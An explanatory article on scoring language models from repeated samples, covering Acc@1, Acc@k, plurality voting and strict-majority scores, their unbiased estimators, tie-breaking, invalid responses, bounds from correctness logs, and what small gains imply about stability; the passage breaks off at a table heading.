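# Acc@1, Acc@k and majority voting over repeated model samples: what a small gain from extra attempts shows about stability and knowledge

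## What do Acc@1, Acc@k and majority voting measure?

Acc@1, Acc@k and majority voting are ways of scoring a language model that answers the same test question more than once. Acc@1 is the accuracy of a single response. Acc@k is the share of questions for which at least one of k responses is right. Majority voting scores only the most common answer among the k responses. Researchers use these scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and many treat the differences between the scores as evidence about how steady a model is and how much it knows.

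The three scores can differ widely for the same model on the same test. In *Select to Know*, He, He and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-instruct-7b, a small open model, medical exam questions from MedQA and collected five responses to each. Of all the responses, 33.5% were right. The most frequent answer was right for 38.3% of the questions, and at least one of the five was right for 67.6%. On FinanceIQ, a set of Chinese finance questions, the corresponding figures were 18.0%, 17.7% and 62.2%, so majority voting did slightly worse than a single response did on average.

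### Why the answers differ

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, the network scores every token in its vocabulary. The software converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, and adds it to the text. A different draw near the start of a response can lead to a different method and a different final answer.

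Temperature, written T, sets how spread out the probabilities are. A token with score z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T). If two candidate tokens have scores 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance at T = 1, 88% at T = 0.5 and 62% at T = 2. As T approaches 0, the top token's probability approaches 100%. Always picking the top token is called greedy decoding, and in principle it produces the same text every time.

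*Rating Roulette* (2025), a study of language models that grade other texts, tried greedy decoding to make grades more consistent, but the grades then matched human judgments less well. Temperature 0 also does not guarantee repeatable results for agents, programs in which a model works through a task in many steps. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) compared twelve agent configurations, and the one that gained most from extra attempts ran at temperature 0. It scored 24.9 percentage points higher with five attempts than with one.

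When the model, prompt and sampling settings are fixed, each question has a success probability q, the chance that one response to it is correct. This probability can vary widely within one benchmark. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) gives q for three programming problems, counting a response from its model, Codex, as correct if it passes the tests. The value is 0.9 for adding 1 to every number in a list, 0.17 for summing the odd numbers in the even positions of a list, and 0.005 for undoing a cipher that rotates characters in groups of three.

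### The definitions

Acc@1 is the expected share of questions that one sampled response answers correctly:

Acc@1 = average of q over the questions

For the three Codex problems that is (0.9 + 0.17 + 0.005)/3, or about 36%.

Acc@k is the expected share of questions for which at least one of k sampled responses is correct. One response fails with probability 1 − q, so k independent responses all fail with probability (1 − q)^k, and

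Acc@k = average of 1 − (1 − q)^k over the questions

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the same expression for each task, with ρ in place of q. With five attempts, the easy Codex problem is almost certain to be solved, the middle one has a 61% chance and the hard one 2.5%, for an Acc@5 of 54%. With 100 attempts, the hard problem reaches 39% and the average 80%. These figures assume that the attempts are independent and that nothing changes between them. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks for agents, states the same condition for its own repeated-attempt probabilities. The figures don't apply to an agent that reads the error message from its first try before trying again.

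The plurality vote, which most papers call majority voting, returns the most frequent answer among the k responses. Write n(a) for the number of responses that give answer a. Then

Vote accuracy = average over the questions of P(the answer with the largest n(a) is correct)

The winning answer needs no actual majority: two votes out of five are enough if every other answer has one. The strict-majority score sets a higher bar and counts a question as solved only when more than half of the responses are correct:

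Strict-majority score = average over the questions of P(more than k/2 responses are correct)

This last quantity depends only on q. Vote accuracy also depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. A correct answer with 30% of the probability easily wins the vote if the errors are scattered, but usually loses if they concentrate on one answer.

Suppose a question has the correct answer 12, and a model answers it five times. The table scores three possible sets of responses.

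| Responses | Share correct | At least one correct? | Plurality vote | More than half correct? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12, 12, 15, 12, 9 | 3 of 5 | yes | 12 (right) | yes |
| 15, 15, 12, 15, 9 | 1 of 5 | yes | 15 (wrong) | no |
| 12, 12, 15, 9, 7 | 2 of 5 | yes | 12 (right) | no |

The first set succeeds on Acc@5, the vote and the strict majority. The second succeeds on Acc@5 but fails the vote, because the right answer appears once and 15 appears three times. In the third, the correct answer, 12, wins the vote with two responses but falls short of a strict majority. On a benchmark of these three questions, the model would have an average accuracy of 40%, an Acc@5 of 100%, a vote accuracy of 67% and a strict-majority score of 33%.

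The any-attempt gain is Acc@k minus Acc@1, and the voting gain is vote accuracy minus Acc@1. Only the voting gain can be negative. In the *Select to Know* figures, MedQA has an any-attempt gain of 34.1 points and a voting gain of 4.8 points, while FinanceIQ has an any-attempt gain of 44.2 points and a voting gain of −0.3 points.

### What each score needs in order to be useful

Acc@k describes a setting in which someone or something can pick out the right response. Programming often provides one, because a developer can run every candidate program against tests. Chen and colleagues describe the score as the result of letting "an oracle with prior knowledge of the unit tests" choose the best of k samples. Codex-S, a further-trained version of their model, solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample and 77.5% with 100 samples and the tests to choose among them. Choosing from the same 100 samples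 by the average probability that the model had assigned to its own tokens yielded 44.5%, so most of the gain depended on having the tests. A code-completion tool that has to show its user a single suggestion must choose without them.

Voting needs no answer key or tests, but it does need answers that software can match with each other. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, limit the method to problems whose final answer comes from a fixed set, and suggest that it could extend to open-ended text given a good measure of whether two responses agree. Even equal numbers can be written differently, so Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, ran final answers through an algebra program that would count 1/√3 and √3/3 as equal. Two correct computer programs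 may share hardly a line, so counting identical texts would be a poor way to vote on them.

Computing the strict-majority score requires marking every response as right or wrong, so the score can be used only for evaluation, not for choosing an answer when the correct one is unknown.

### Names for the same scores, and one name for two scores

Papers and evaluation tools use a crowd of labels for these quantities.

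| Label | Usual meaning |
| --- | --- |
| pass@1, avg@k, avg@n | Acc@1 |
| pass@k | Acc@k |
| maj@k, maj1@k, self-consistency | plurality vote |
| cons@k | plurality vote in some sources, strict-majority score in others |
| pass^k | all-correct rate: the share of questions for which all k responses are correct |

The label cons@k is the most confusing of these. He and colleagues define their Cons@5 as majority-vote accuracy. AISBench's *Accuracy Evaluation Scenarios*, a manual page for an evaluation tool, defines cons@k as the share of questions with more than k/2 correct responses, but also calls the result majority-voting accuracy. In the third row of the five-response table, an ordinary vote gets the question right, but AISBench's formula scores it zero. So cons@5 figures from different sources may not be comparable.

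A score for "one attempt" can also mean either the average success rate of sampled responses or the success rate of a single greedy response per problem. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) uses the average, which is Acc@1, and calls it pass@1. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a study of legal document reading, averages over all twelve responses it has for each item. Lewkowycz and colleagues instead decoded greedily when they took one solution per problem, and sampled at temperature 0.6 when they took many. Subtracting a greedy score from a vote score mixes the effect of voting with the effect of switching from greedy decoding to sampling, so the result is not quite the voting gain defined above.

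### Repeated samples are not a ranked list

Older fields use scores that look like Acc@k but work differently. An image classifier processes a picture once and ranks all possible labels, and its top-5 accuracy is the share of pictures whose true label is among the first five. Search engines and retrieval systems have similar scores for the first k results. In both cases, a single run produces one list of distinct items.

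Unlike the entries in a ranked list, ten responses from a language model may all give the same answer. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a system that ranks all four always has a top-4 accuracy of 100%, but a model that picks the same wrong option every time has an Acc@4 of zero. A low Acc@k can therefore result from a model repeating one wrong answer.

Haffoudhi, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026) use both kinds of score in *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* The task is to decide which entry in a knowledge base a name refers to, such as whether "Mercury" is the planet, the chemical element or the singer. A first model ranks the candidates, and "Acc@10" is the share of names whose correct entry is in its top ten. A second model then chooses from that shortlist ten separate times, and Pass@k and Maj@k are computed from those ten choices. A reader who mistook Acc@10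 for a repeated-sampling score would think the second model was far better than it is. *A Survey on Evaluating Large Language Models in Code Generation Tasks* (2024) could lead readers to the same mistake, because it describes pass@k in terms of the "top k generated code snippets", as though the snippets had been ranked.

The confusion has some basis in history. Chen and colleagues, who popularized pass@k, credited it to *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019), which translated pseudocode into C++ programs. *SPoC* reported "success rate at B", the share of test cases for which the system produced an acceptable program within B trials. The system worked down a ranked list of candidate programs, starting with the most probable. A budget of 100 trials raised its success rate from about 25% to 44.7%. Chen and colleagues used independent random samples instead, and solved 28.8% of their 164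 problems with one sample and 70.2% with 100. They also supplied the estimator that most later papers use.

The following year, Wang and colleagues introduced voting over samples, which they named self-consistency. They had a model write out its reasoning many times and kept the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. They hypothesised that correct lines of reasoning tend to agree on the final answer more than faulty ones do. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, PaLM-540B's accuracy rose from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4% with a vote over 40 samples.

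### The inference from a small gain

A large any-attempt gain is usually taken to mean that the model can reach the answer but does not reach it every time. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* treats a large gap as a sign that an agent could solve many tasks if it had several tries to find the right path. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* uses the term "latent ability". *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* more cautiously says that the gap reveals solutions the current model produces inconsistently, and that pass@k neither predicts nor bounds what the model could do after more training.

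Even if a large gain means that the model has knowledge it retrieves unreliably, a small gain does not necessarily mean that there is nothing left to retrieve, though several results seem to fit that reading. In *SafeLawBench* (2025), a legal safety benchmark, models whose scores varied little between runs also changed little under voting. *SSRL* (2025) found only marginal gains from voting on knowledge-heavy search questions, and suggested that the same wrong answers may keep recurring. In *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1* (2026), extra attempts helped a Qwen model little because its single response already solved nearly every problem that repeated sampling could solve.

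*ShadowBench* (2026), a benchmark of factual knowledge, reports that accuracy in one of its categories had a standard deviation of 0.04 percentage points around a mean of 57.78% over five trials. The paper calls such low variance "definitive proof" that the patterns it found are fixed properties of how models represent knowledge. A steady average isn't enough to prove this, because individual results can change while the average barely moves. If a model had an even chance of answering each of 10,000 questions correctly, its accuracy would typically vary by only about half a percentage point from run to run, but some 5,000 individual results would differ between any two runs.

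AISBench provides a table of diagnoses for different combinations of scores, marked as for reference only. One row diagnoses low pass@k with high cons@k as "systematic bias". That combination can never occur under AISBench's own formulas, because a question with mostly correct responses has at least one correct response. The row makes sense only if cons@k measures answer stability, which is how often the answers agree, right or wrong. The formula instead measures correctness, and a model that gives five different wrong answers to a question is perfectly stable in correctness even though its answers never agree.

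This inference has two steps. The first is that if extra attempts or a vote add little to Acc@1, the model is stable. The second is that if the model is stable, it does not know the answers to the questions it still gets wrong.

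## How are the scores computed from stored responses?

The definitions so far use the success probability q, which nobody can observe directly. An evaluator instead has a stored pool of n responses per question, c of them correct. Acc@1 is the easiest score to compute, because its estimate is c/n. For a question with n = 10 and c = 2, the estimate is 20%.

### Estimating Acc@k

To estimate Acc@5, imagine picking five of the ten responses at random, without repeats, and checking whether any of the five is correct. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to pick the five responses, and C(8, 5) = 56 of them use only the eight wrong ones. The estimate is therefore 1 − 56/252, or 77.8%. In general, for one question,

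Acc@k estimate = 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k)

This estimator is unbiased: if someone repeated the whole evaluation many times, its average would equal the true value, 1 − (1 − q)^k. Any five of ten independent responses are as good as five fresh ones, so each of the 252 choices has probability (1 − q)^5 of containing no correct response. The choices overlap heavily, but an average of overlapping quantities still has the right expected value. Chen and colleagues prove the same thing by summing over every possible number i of correct responses:

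Expected value of C(n−c, k)/C(n, k)
= Σ [C(n−i, k)/C(n, k)] · C(n, i) · q^i · (1 − q)^(n−i)
= (1 − q)^k · Σ C(n−k, i) · q^i · (1 − q)^(n−k−i)
= (1 − q)^k

The last sum adds up all the probabilities of a binomial distribution, so it equals 1.

A simpler calculation puts c/n in place of q in 1 − (1 − q)^k. For the example, this gives 1 − 0.8^5, or 67.2%, about ten points lower. That would be exactly right if q were 0.2, but the evaluator knows only c, which varies from one evaluation to the next. The table shows the effect of this variation when q is 0.2.

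| Correct responses out of 10 | Chance of this count | Shortcut for Acc@5 | Unbiased estimate of Acc@5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 26.8% | 41.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 30.2% | 67.2% | 77.8% |
| 3 | 20.1% | 83.2% | 91.7% |
| 4 | 8.8% | 92.2% | 97.6% |
| 5 | 2.6% | 96.9% | 99.6% |
| 6 or more | 0.6% | about 99% or more | 100% |
| Average, weighted by chance | | 59.4% | 67.2% |

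The shortcut is almost eight points too low on average because it amounts to drawing with replacement, so the same wrong response can appear several times among the five. Chen and colleagues found that some bias remains even when n is more than five times k. The bias shrinks as n grows, so a model can seem better only because someone stored more of its responses. The shortcut is especially risky for detecting a small any-attempt gain, since it understates the gain.

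The binomial numbers get huge (C(200, 100) has 59 digits), so software usually multiplies small factors instead:

Acc@k estimate = 1 − (1 − k/(n−c+1)) × … × (1 − k/n)

For the example that is 1 − (4/9)(1/2), again 77.8%.

With n = k, the formula returns 1 for a question if any response was correct and 0 otherwise. Kulal and colleagues computed their score this way. This is also unbiased, but noisier than using a larger n, so Chen and colleagues generated 200 responses per problem to estimate scores for k up to 100. AISBench explains the advantage of having n much larger than k, but its current implementation takes both numbers from a single setting, so they are always equal.

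### Averaging Acc@1 instead of taking the first response

With k = 1, the estimator reduces to c/n, the average score over all stored responses. Some evaluators score only the first response to each question, which is also unbiased but ignores most of the data. The variance of one response's score is q(1 − q), and averaging n independent responses divides it by n. On a test of 100 questions that all have q = 0.2, the score from first responses would typically differ from the true Acc@1 by four percentage points, while the average over ten responses per question would typically differ by 1.3 points.

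The extra noise affects both gains because each subtracts Acc@1. If the first responses are correct more often than usual by chance, the any-attempt gain looks too small even though the model hasn't changed. Averaging reduces this noise but doesn't remove it, so a small gain still needs a confidence interval.

### Averaging over questions

The benchmark score is the average of the per-question estimates. Pooling the responses from all questions and applying the formula once gives the wrong answer. Suppose a model gets all ten responses right on one question and all ten wrong on another. Its Acc@5 is 100% on the first and 0% on the second, for an average of 50%. Pooling the 20 responses, ten of them correct, would give 1 − C(10, 5)/C(20, 5), or 98.4%. Acc@1 is also 50%, so the any-attempt gain is zero, but pooling would make it appear to be 48 points.

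Questions can also have different numbers of usable responses. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study of questions about long videos, stored eight responses per question, and 1.1% of the responses on its main benchmark contained no answer that the software could extract. The study left these out and averaged the remaining scores within each question, then across questions, so that every question counted equally. Other evaluators count a missing answer as wrong. If two of ten responses are correct and five have no answer, Acc@1 for that question is 40% when missing answers are left out and 20% when they count as wrong.

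### Votes over subsets

The same idea works for voting. To estimate the accuracy of a vote over k responses, take every subset of size k in the pool, hold the vote in each, and average the results. Consider again the five responses 12, 12, 15, 9 and 7, where 12 is correct, and suppose the vote uses three of them. There are ten subsets:

- Three contain both 12s, and 12 wins.
- Six contain one 12 and two different wrong answers. All three answers tie, so 12 wins a third of the time if the software breaks ties at random.
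- One contains no 12.

Vote accuracy is (3 + 6/3)/10, or 50%. If all three wrong answers had been 15, the six subsets with one correct answer would each have held two 15s, and vote accuracy would have been 30%.

Listing all subsets soon becomes impractical, since a pool of 64 responses has 27.5 billion subsets of size nine. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, a study of two small models on hard science questions, Bahuguna (2026) used every subset when there were at most 5,000 and otherwise drew 2,000 at random. Random draws add sampling error, which is better avoided when measuring a voting gain of a point or less.

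### Ties

Choosing at random among the leading answers is a fair way to break a tie. Equivalently, the correct answer can receive 1/t credit when it is one of t tied answers. Choosing the tied answer that appeared first is also fair if the responses are independent, since every tied answer is equally likely to come first. Haffoudhi and colleagues used this rule for their ten-response votes.

Under either rule, two votes cannot beat one. If the two responses agree, the vote returns their shared answer. If they disagree, it returns one of them at random, or the first. In every case the result is as accurate as a single response:

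q² + ½ · 2q(1 − q) = q

A voting gain of zero at k = 2 follows from the arithmetic, so it cannot be evidence that the model is stable. Counting ties as wrong would instead give an accuracy of q², which would reduce 60% to 36% and make voting look harmful.

Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, proves more generally that, for questions with two possible answers, any even number of votes is exactly as accurate as the odd number just below it. For example, a fourth vote can matter only when it turns a 2–1 result into a 2–2 tie. The tie is as likely to replace a correct majority as a wrong one, with probability 3q²(1 − q)² in each case. Either way, it changes the result half the time, so the gains and losses cancel.

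With more possible answers, voting over four samples can be more accurate than voting over three. If q is 0.4 and no wrong answer ever repeats, the voted answer is right 49.6% of the time with three samples and 61.1% with four.

*Selecting or Solving?* compared majority voting with a second model that picked one of the candidate answers. Votes tied on 4.0% of the questions in one benchmark and 6.3% in another. Switching between three tie-breaking rules that ignored the answer key changed the measured difference between the two methods by up to 1.2 points. Resolving ties for or against the correct answer widened the range to as much as 4.3 points. The study therefore did not rank results less than about 1.2 points apart, which seems a sensible precaution for small voting gains as well.

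Some tie rules change what the score measures. *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) considers abstaining after a tie, or asking for more responses until one answer leads, in which case k is no longer fixed. The reported rule also has to match the code. Bahuguna reported random tie-breaking in two versions of the paper before correcting the error. The program had taken the alphabetically first of the tied answers, which affected only the third decimal place of the results.

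### Invalid responses

A response may run out of tokens, refuse, or name an option that does not exist. There are at least three ways for a vote to treat it:

- The response casts no vote but still uses up one of the k attempts.
- The software discards it beforehand, so that the vote always has k valid responses. Bahuguna did this.
- The invalid responses count as votes for one shared wrong answer.

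If one response is correct and two are invalid, the correct answer wins when the vote excludes invalid responses and loses 2–1 when it counts them as the same answer. A voting rule must also specify what it returns when no response is valid, as Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*.

Gui, Chen and Shen (2026), in *Which Answers Agree?*, measured how the handling of invalid responses affects majority votes over nine responses. Counting them as one shared wrong answer, instead of as abstentions, changed accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points on two benchmarks where invalid responses were rare. On an older set of stored responses, of which 22.6% were invalid, accuracy changed by up to 49.1 points. The largest change was for Vicuna-13B, an older open model, on Snarks, a task with two answer options. Its vote accuracy fell from 68.3% to 19.2%.

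Vicuna's Acc@1 on the same task was 28.2%, with invalid responses counted as wrong. Voting therefore changes the score by either +40 or −9 points, depending on whether one line of the scoring code excludes invalid responses from the vote. Much of the 40-point gain must come from excluding these responses, which lower Acc@1. A gain like this shows that the model often failed to give a usable answer, which is a different problem from giving inconsistent answers.

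### Equivalent answers

In majority voting, a correct answer loses votes when the software counts its equivalent forms separately. In one maths question that Gui and colleagues examined, four correct responses ended in 11/2 and nine in 5.5. Both forms matched the answer key, but the grouping rule counted them as different answers, which split the correct answer's 13 votes. This doesn't affect Acc@1 and Acc@k, which depend only on whether each response is correct.

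Using the answer key to merge the two forms would be cheating, because a deployed system has no key. Gui and colleagues did this only as a reference, to see how many votes their rule was losing. Merging with the key raised vote accuracy from 54.9% to 55.8% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

How the software extracts answers can matter far more than how it groups them. Accepting only the last boxed answer in each response left 36.5% of this model's responses with no usable answer and lowered its vote accuracy to 37.4%. The same rule lowered the vote accuracy of a version with further training only from 78.5% to 78.4%. The further training would therefore seem to add 41 points to vote accuracy under the boxed-answer rule, but 24 under the more flexible rule.

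### What correctness labels leave open

Many evaluation logs record only whether each response was right or wrong. This is enough to compute Acc@1, Acc@k, the strict-majority score (the share of subsets with more than k/2 correct responses) and the all-correct rate, C(c, k)/C(n, k). It isn't enough to compute the plurality vote.

Gui and colleagues illustrate this with a pool of 20 valid responses, eight of which give the same correct answer, and draw nine responses for each vote. If the 12 wrong responses all agree, vote accuracy is 20.5%. If they all differ, it is 97.8%. Acc@1 is 40% and Acc@9 is 99.9% in both cases, yet vote accuracy is 19.5 points below Acc@1 in the first case and 57.8 points above it in the second.

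These two figures are the lowest and highest possible. Let R be the number of correct responses in a random subset of size k. If the wrong responses all agree, the correct answer needs more than half of the votes, or half of them and a lucky tie-break:

Lower bound = P(R > k/2) + ½ P(R = k/2)

If they all differ, two correct responses are enough to win, and a single one enters a k-way tie:

Upper bound = P(R ≥ 2) + (1/k) P(R = 1)

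Every other arrangement falls within this range, because merging two wrong answers never helps the correct answer win the vote and splitting one never hurts it. The bounds assume that all correct responses have the same normalised answer, which is not true in the 11/2 and 5.5 example.

Knowing the question format and the number of invalid responses narrows the range. On a multiple-choice question with four options, the 12 wrong responses cannot all differ. The best case for the correct answer is four responses for each wrong option, which lowers the upper bound from 97.8% to 70.3%. If the log doesn't record the number of invalid responses, every incorrect response might have been an abstention, and a single correct response would then be enough to win.

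Gui and colleagues applied the bounds to the 1,403,520 responses that Hariri and colleagues had released, from 24 model configurations with 80 responses per question. For four of these configurations, they studied how extra information changed the bounds on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions. With correctness labels alone, the gap between the bounds was 16.3 to 33.5 points for majority votes over nine responses. The gap fell to between 11.4 and 21.5 points when they added the number of invalid responses, and to between 7.8 and 14.0 points when they added the number of options, which is still far too wide to detect a voting gain of a few points.

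The strict-majority score is a poor substitute for plurality accuracy, which was higher by a median of 5.8 points across 104 combinations of model and task. Scoring a log with AISBench's cons@k formula would leave out that part of the gain from voting.

### Exact vote accuracy from answer counts

If the log records how many responses gave each answer, vote accuracy for the pool is a single number rather than a range. Because the vote depends only on these counts, Gui and colleagues can compute its accuracy without listing subsets, using a method they call Plurality-U. For each possible number r of correct responses in a subset of k, the method counts the ways to fill the other k − r places so that no wrong answer gets more than r votes, and tracks how many wrong answers tie at r.

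The 70.3% figure shows how this works. There are eight correct responses, three wrong answers with four responses each, and nine votes. Take the case r = 3. There are C(8, 3) = 56 ways to choose the correct responses, and six wrong ones fill the remaining places:

| Split of the six wrong votes | Ways to choose them | Credit for the correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2, 2, 2 | 216 | 1 |
| 3, 2, 1 in any order | 576 | 1/2 |
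| 3, 3, 0 in any order | 48 | 1/3 |
| Any split with a 4 | 84 | 0 |

The credits total 216 + 288 + 16 = 520, so this case contributes 56 × 520 = 29,120. The contribution is 54,600 for r = 4 and 34,420 for five or more correct responses. When r is below 3, some wrong answer always has more votes than the correct one, so the contribution is zero. The total is 118,140 out of C(20, 9) = 167,960 subsets, or 70.3%. To keep the calculation manageable, the general method adds the wrong answers one at a time and stores only the number of wrong votes so far and the number of ties.

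The result is exact for the stored pool, and it is also an unbiased estimate of how a vote over k fresh responses would perform if the stored responses are independent draws under fixed settings. In a timing study of 50 questions, sampling 2,000 subsets instead gave typical errors of 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points and took longer than the exact method in 14 of 15 settings. The exception was a pool where the responses to a typical question contained 22 different answers.

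Gui and colleagues also asked whether a log without answer counts can show that 17 votes are better than nine. Subtracting one set of bounds from the other gives a wider range than necessary, because it allows the wrong responses to agree in the nine-vote calculation and differ in the 17-vote one, though both use the same pool. Requiring the same arrangement of wrong responses in both calculations narrowed the range by a median of 77.7% on SuperGPQA. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a recent open model, the range was −7.7 to +9.8 points without this requirement and −1.0 to +2.9 points with it. The true change, computed from the full counts, was +0.25 points.

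Even the narrower range included zero in 17 of the 18 pools tested, so it rarely showed whether more votes help. Those 17 included all four SuperGPQA pools, where the true changes were only 0.2 to 0.6 points. Labels and option counts are sometimes enough to determine whether more votes help on a particular question, but for a whole benchmark one usually needs the answer counts.

### What a log must keep

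| Stored for each question | What it allows |
| --- | --- |
| Number of responses and number correct | Acc@1, Acc@k, strict-majority score and all-correct rate for any k up to n; wide bounds on vote accuracy |
| Also the number of invalid responses and of answer options | Narrower bounds on vote accuracy |
| Also the count of each normalised answer, with its correctness | Exact vote accuracy for any k up to n |
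| Also the full text of every response | The same scores under a different extraction or grouping rule |

The log should include the number of responses for every question, even when the plan was to collect the same number throughout. In Bahuguna's data, one model had 64 responses for most questions, but 47 questions had 65 to 72 because extra responses were left over from earlier runs. The log should also include the rules for extracting and grouping answers, breaking ties and handling invalid responses, since even an exact calculation holds only under those rules.

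Hariri and colleagues argue that the score describes a whole inference system, so evaluators should also report the prompt template, sampling settings, stopping rule and numerical settings. Random seeds and response order are also worth keeping. None of the sources that Gui and colleagues used recorded its seeds, so nobody can check from those logs whether the responses were independent, as the estimates for fresh responses assume.

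## What determines how much extra attempts can add?

Suppose two models both have an Acc@1 of 70%. Model A always gets the same 70% of the questions right and the other 30% wrong, so its success probability q is 1 on the first group and 0 on the second. Model B has a q of 0.7 on every question. With one response per question, both models score about 70%, but even a second attempt at each question would show the difference between them.

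| | Acc@1 | Acc@5 | Strict majority of five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Model B | 70% | 99.8% | 83.7% |

Model B gets all five responses wrong with a probability of only 0.3^5, or 0.24%. Its strict-majority score adds up the chances of three, four and five correct responses:

10(0.7)³(0.3)² + 5(0.7)⁴(0.3) + (0.7)⁵ = 83.7%

Both models have the same average q, and the gains depend on how q varies around that average. If every q is 0 or 1, extra attempts add nothing. They add most when q is well away from both values. Most real models fall between A and B, and the practical problem is to infer the distribution of q from the gain.

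### What a small any-attempt gain implies

Start with two attempts. Writing E for the average over questions,

Acc@2 − Acc@1 = E[1 − (1 − q)² − q] = E[q(1 − q)]

A second attempt helps only if the first is wrong and the second is right, which happens with probability q(1 − q). The opposite order is equally likely, so the gain is half the rate at which two responses to the same question differ in correctness. The gain is zero for model A and 21 percentage points for model B.

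The same quantity appears when one splits up the variance of a single score. Pick a question at random, sample one response, and record 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. With μ for Acc@1, the variance of this score is

μ(1 − μ) = Var(q) + E[q(1 − q)]

The first part comes from differences between questions, and the second from randomness between responses to the same question. Both models have a total variance of 0.21. For model A, all of it comes from differences between questions, and for model B, all of it comes from randomness between responses.

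With k attempts, the gain on one question is (1 − q)(1 − (1 − q)^(k−1)). For k ≥ 2, this is at least q(1 − q), so the any-attempt gain is an upper limit on E[q(1 − q)]. If five attempts add 2 points, two responses to the same question differ in correctness at most 4% of the time. This is strong evidence of high correctness stability, the extent to which repeated responses to a question are all right or all wrong.

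The table shows how much a single question adds to the gain at k = 5.

| q | Contribution to Acc@5 − Acc@1 |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.039 |
| 0.05 | 0.176 |
| 0.2 | 0.472 |
| 0.33 | 0.535 |
| 0.5 | 0.469 |
| 0.8 | 0.200 |
| 0.9 | 0.100 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0 |

Each question with q between 0.2 and 0.8 gains about 0.2 or more from extra attempts. If the benchmark score gains 2 points, at most about 10% of the questions can be in that range, or about 4% if their q is near 0.5.

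The counts in a log give similar limits, with no assumption about q. If the log has five responses per question, a question with one wrong response has a gain of 0.2, and a question with four wrong responses has a gain of 0.8. Questions with all right or all wrong responses have no gain. An average gain of 2 points therefore means that at most 10% of the questions have a mixture of right and wrong responses. Because no question can have a gain above 0.8, a large average gain also sets a minimum for that share. The MedQA figures from *Select to Know* had an any-attempt gain of 34.1 points with five responses, so at least 43% of those questions must have had mixed results.

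As the top rows of the table show, a question with q = 0.01 adds only 0.039 to the gain at k = 5, so if such questions made up half of a benchmark, they would add only about 2 points. With 100 attempts, the model would solve 63% of them. Correctness on these questions is very stable, since nearly every response is wrong. But the model can produce the right answer, and five attempts are too few to show it.

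How fast Acc@k keeps rising at large k depends on how many questions have a q close to zero. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the relation. If the density of q near zero is about c·q^(α−1), then for large k

1 − Acc@k ≈ c·Γ(α)·k^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. If q is spread evenly from 0 to 1, then c and α are both 1 and the failure rate is about 1/k (exactly 1/(k + 1)). If α is 0.5, halving the failure rate takes four times as many attempts. Any questions with q exactly 0 remain unsolved however large k gets. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves a result in both directions: −log(Acc@k) falls as a power of k if, and only if, the distribution of q has a power-law shape near zero.

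Extrapolating from a few attempts is therefore risky, because it depends on the part of the distribution that is hardest to estimate from those attempts. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) tested one way of fitting a beta distribution to estimated success rates. The true rates came from a uniform distribution, but the fitted distribution put too much weight near zero, so it would underestimate Acc@k at large k.

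### Gains near 100%

Extra attempts cannot add more than 1 − Acc@1. With two attempts, the limit is Acc@1 × (1 − Acc@1), which is 1.96 percentage points for a model with an Acc@1 of 98%. Such a model can gain little from extra attempts, whatever it does on the questions it sometimes gets wrong.

A second attempt can add 1.5 points both for a model with an Acc@1 of 50% and for one with an Acc@1 of 98%. In both cases, two responses to the same question differ in correctness 3% of the time. But after a wrong response, a second try succeeds 3% of the time for the first model (1.5/50) and 75% of the time for the second (1.5/2). Inferring from the small gain that the remaining errors are permanent would therefore be roughly right for the first model and badly wrong for the second.

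Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran into the same problem with voting gains. The study compared models that write out a long chain of reasoning with models that do not, using eight responses per question. On MATH-500, voting added 1.1 points for the reasoning models and 3.5 points for the others, which suggests that voting is three times as useful without reasoning. But the reasoning models already had accuracies of about 95% or more. Dividing each gain by the room left for improvement,

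(vote accuracy − Acc@1)/(1 − Acc@1)

gives 0.250 for the reasoning models and 0.249 for the others. On the other four benchmarks, where both groups were further from 100%, the reasoning models gained the larger share, 0.163 against 0.091. Althoubi dropped the threefold difference as a finding.

### Steady scores with changing answers

A model can be perfectly stable in correctness while its wrong answers keep changing. For example, one version of model A might never give the same wrong answer twice, while another repeats a single wrong answer on each question it fails. Acc@k and vote accuracy would be 70% for both at every k, but two responses to the same question would match only 70% of the time in the first version and always in the second.

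The any-attempt gain depends only on q, so it doesn't measure how stable the model's answers are on questions it always fails. Whether the first version counts as stable depends on what the evaluator cares about.

Real models lie between these extremes. Althoubi measured the chance that two wrong responses to the same question give the same answer. If n responses to a question are wrong and n(a) of them give answer a, the estimate is

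Σ n(a)(n(a) − 1)/(n(n − 1))

For the wrong answers 15, 15, 15, 9 and 7, this is 6/20, or 30%. The study averaged the estimate over questions with at least two wrong responses. The table shows the results for Qwen3-32B, an open model whose reasoning mode can be turned on or off without changing its weights.

| Benchmark | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
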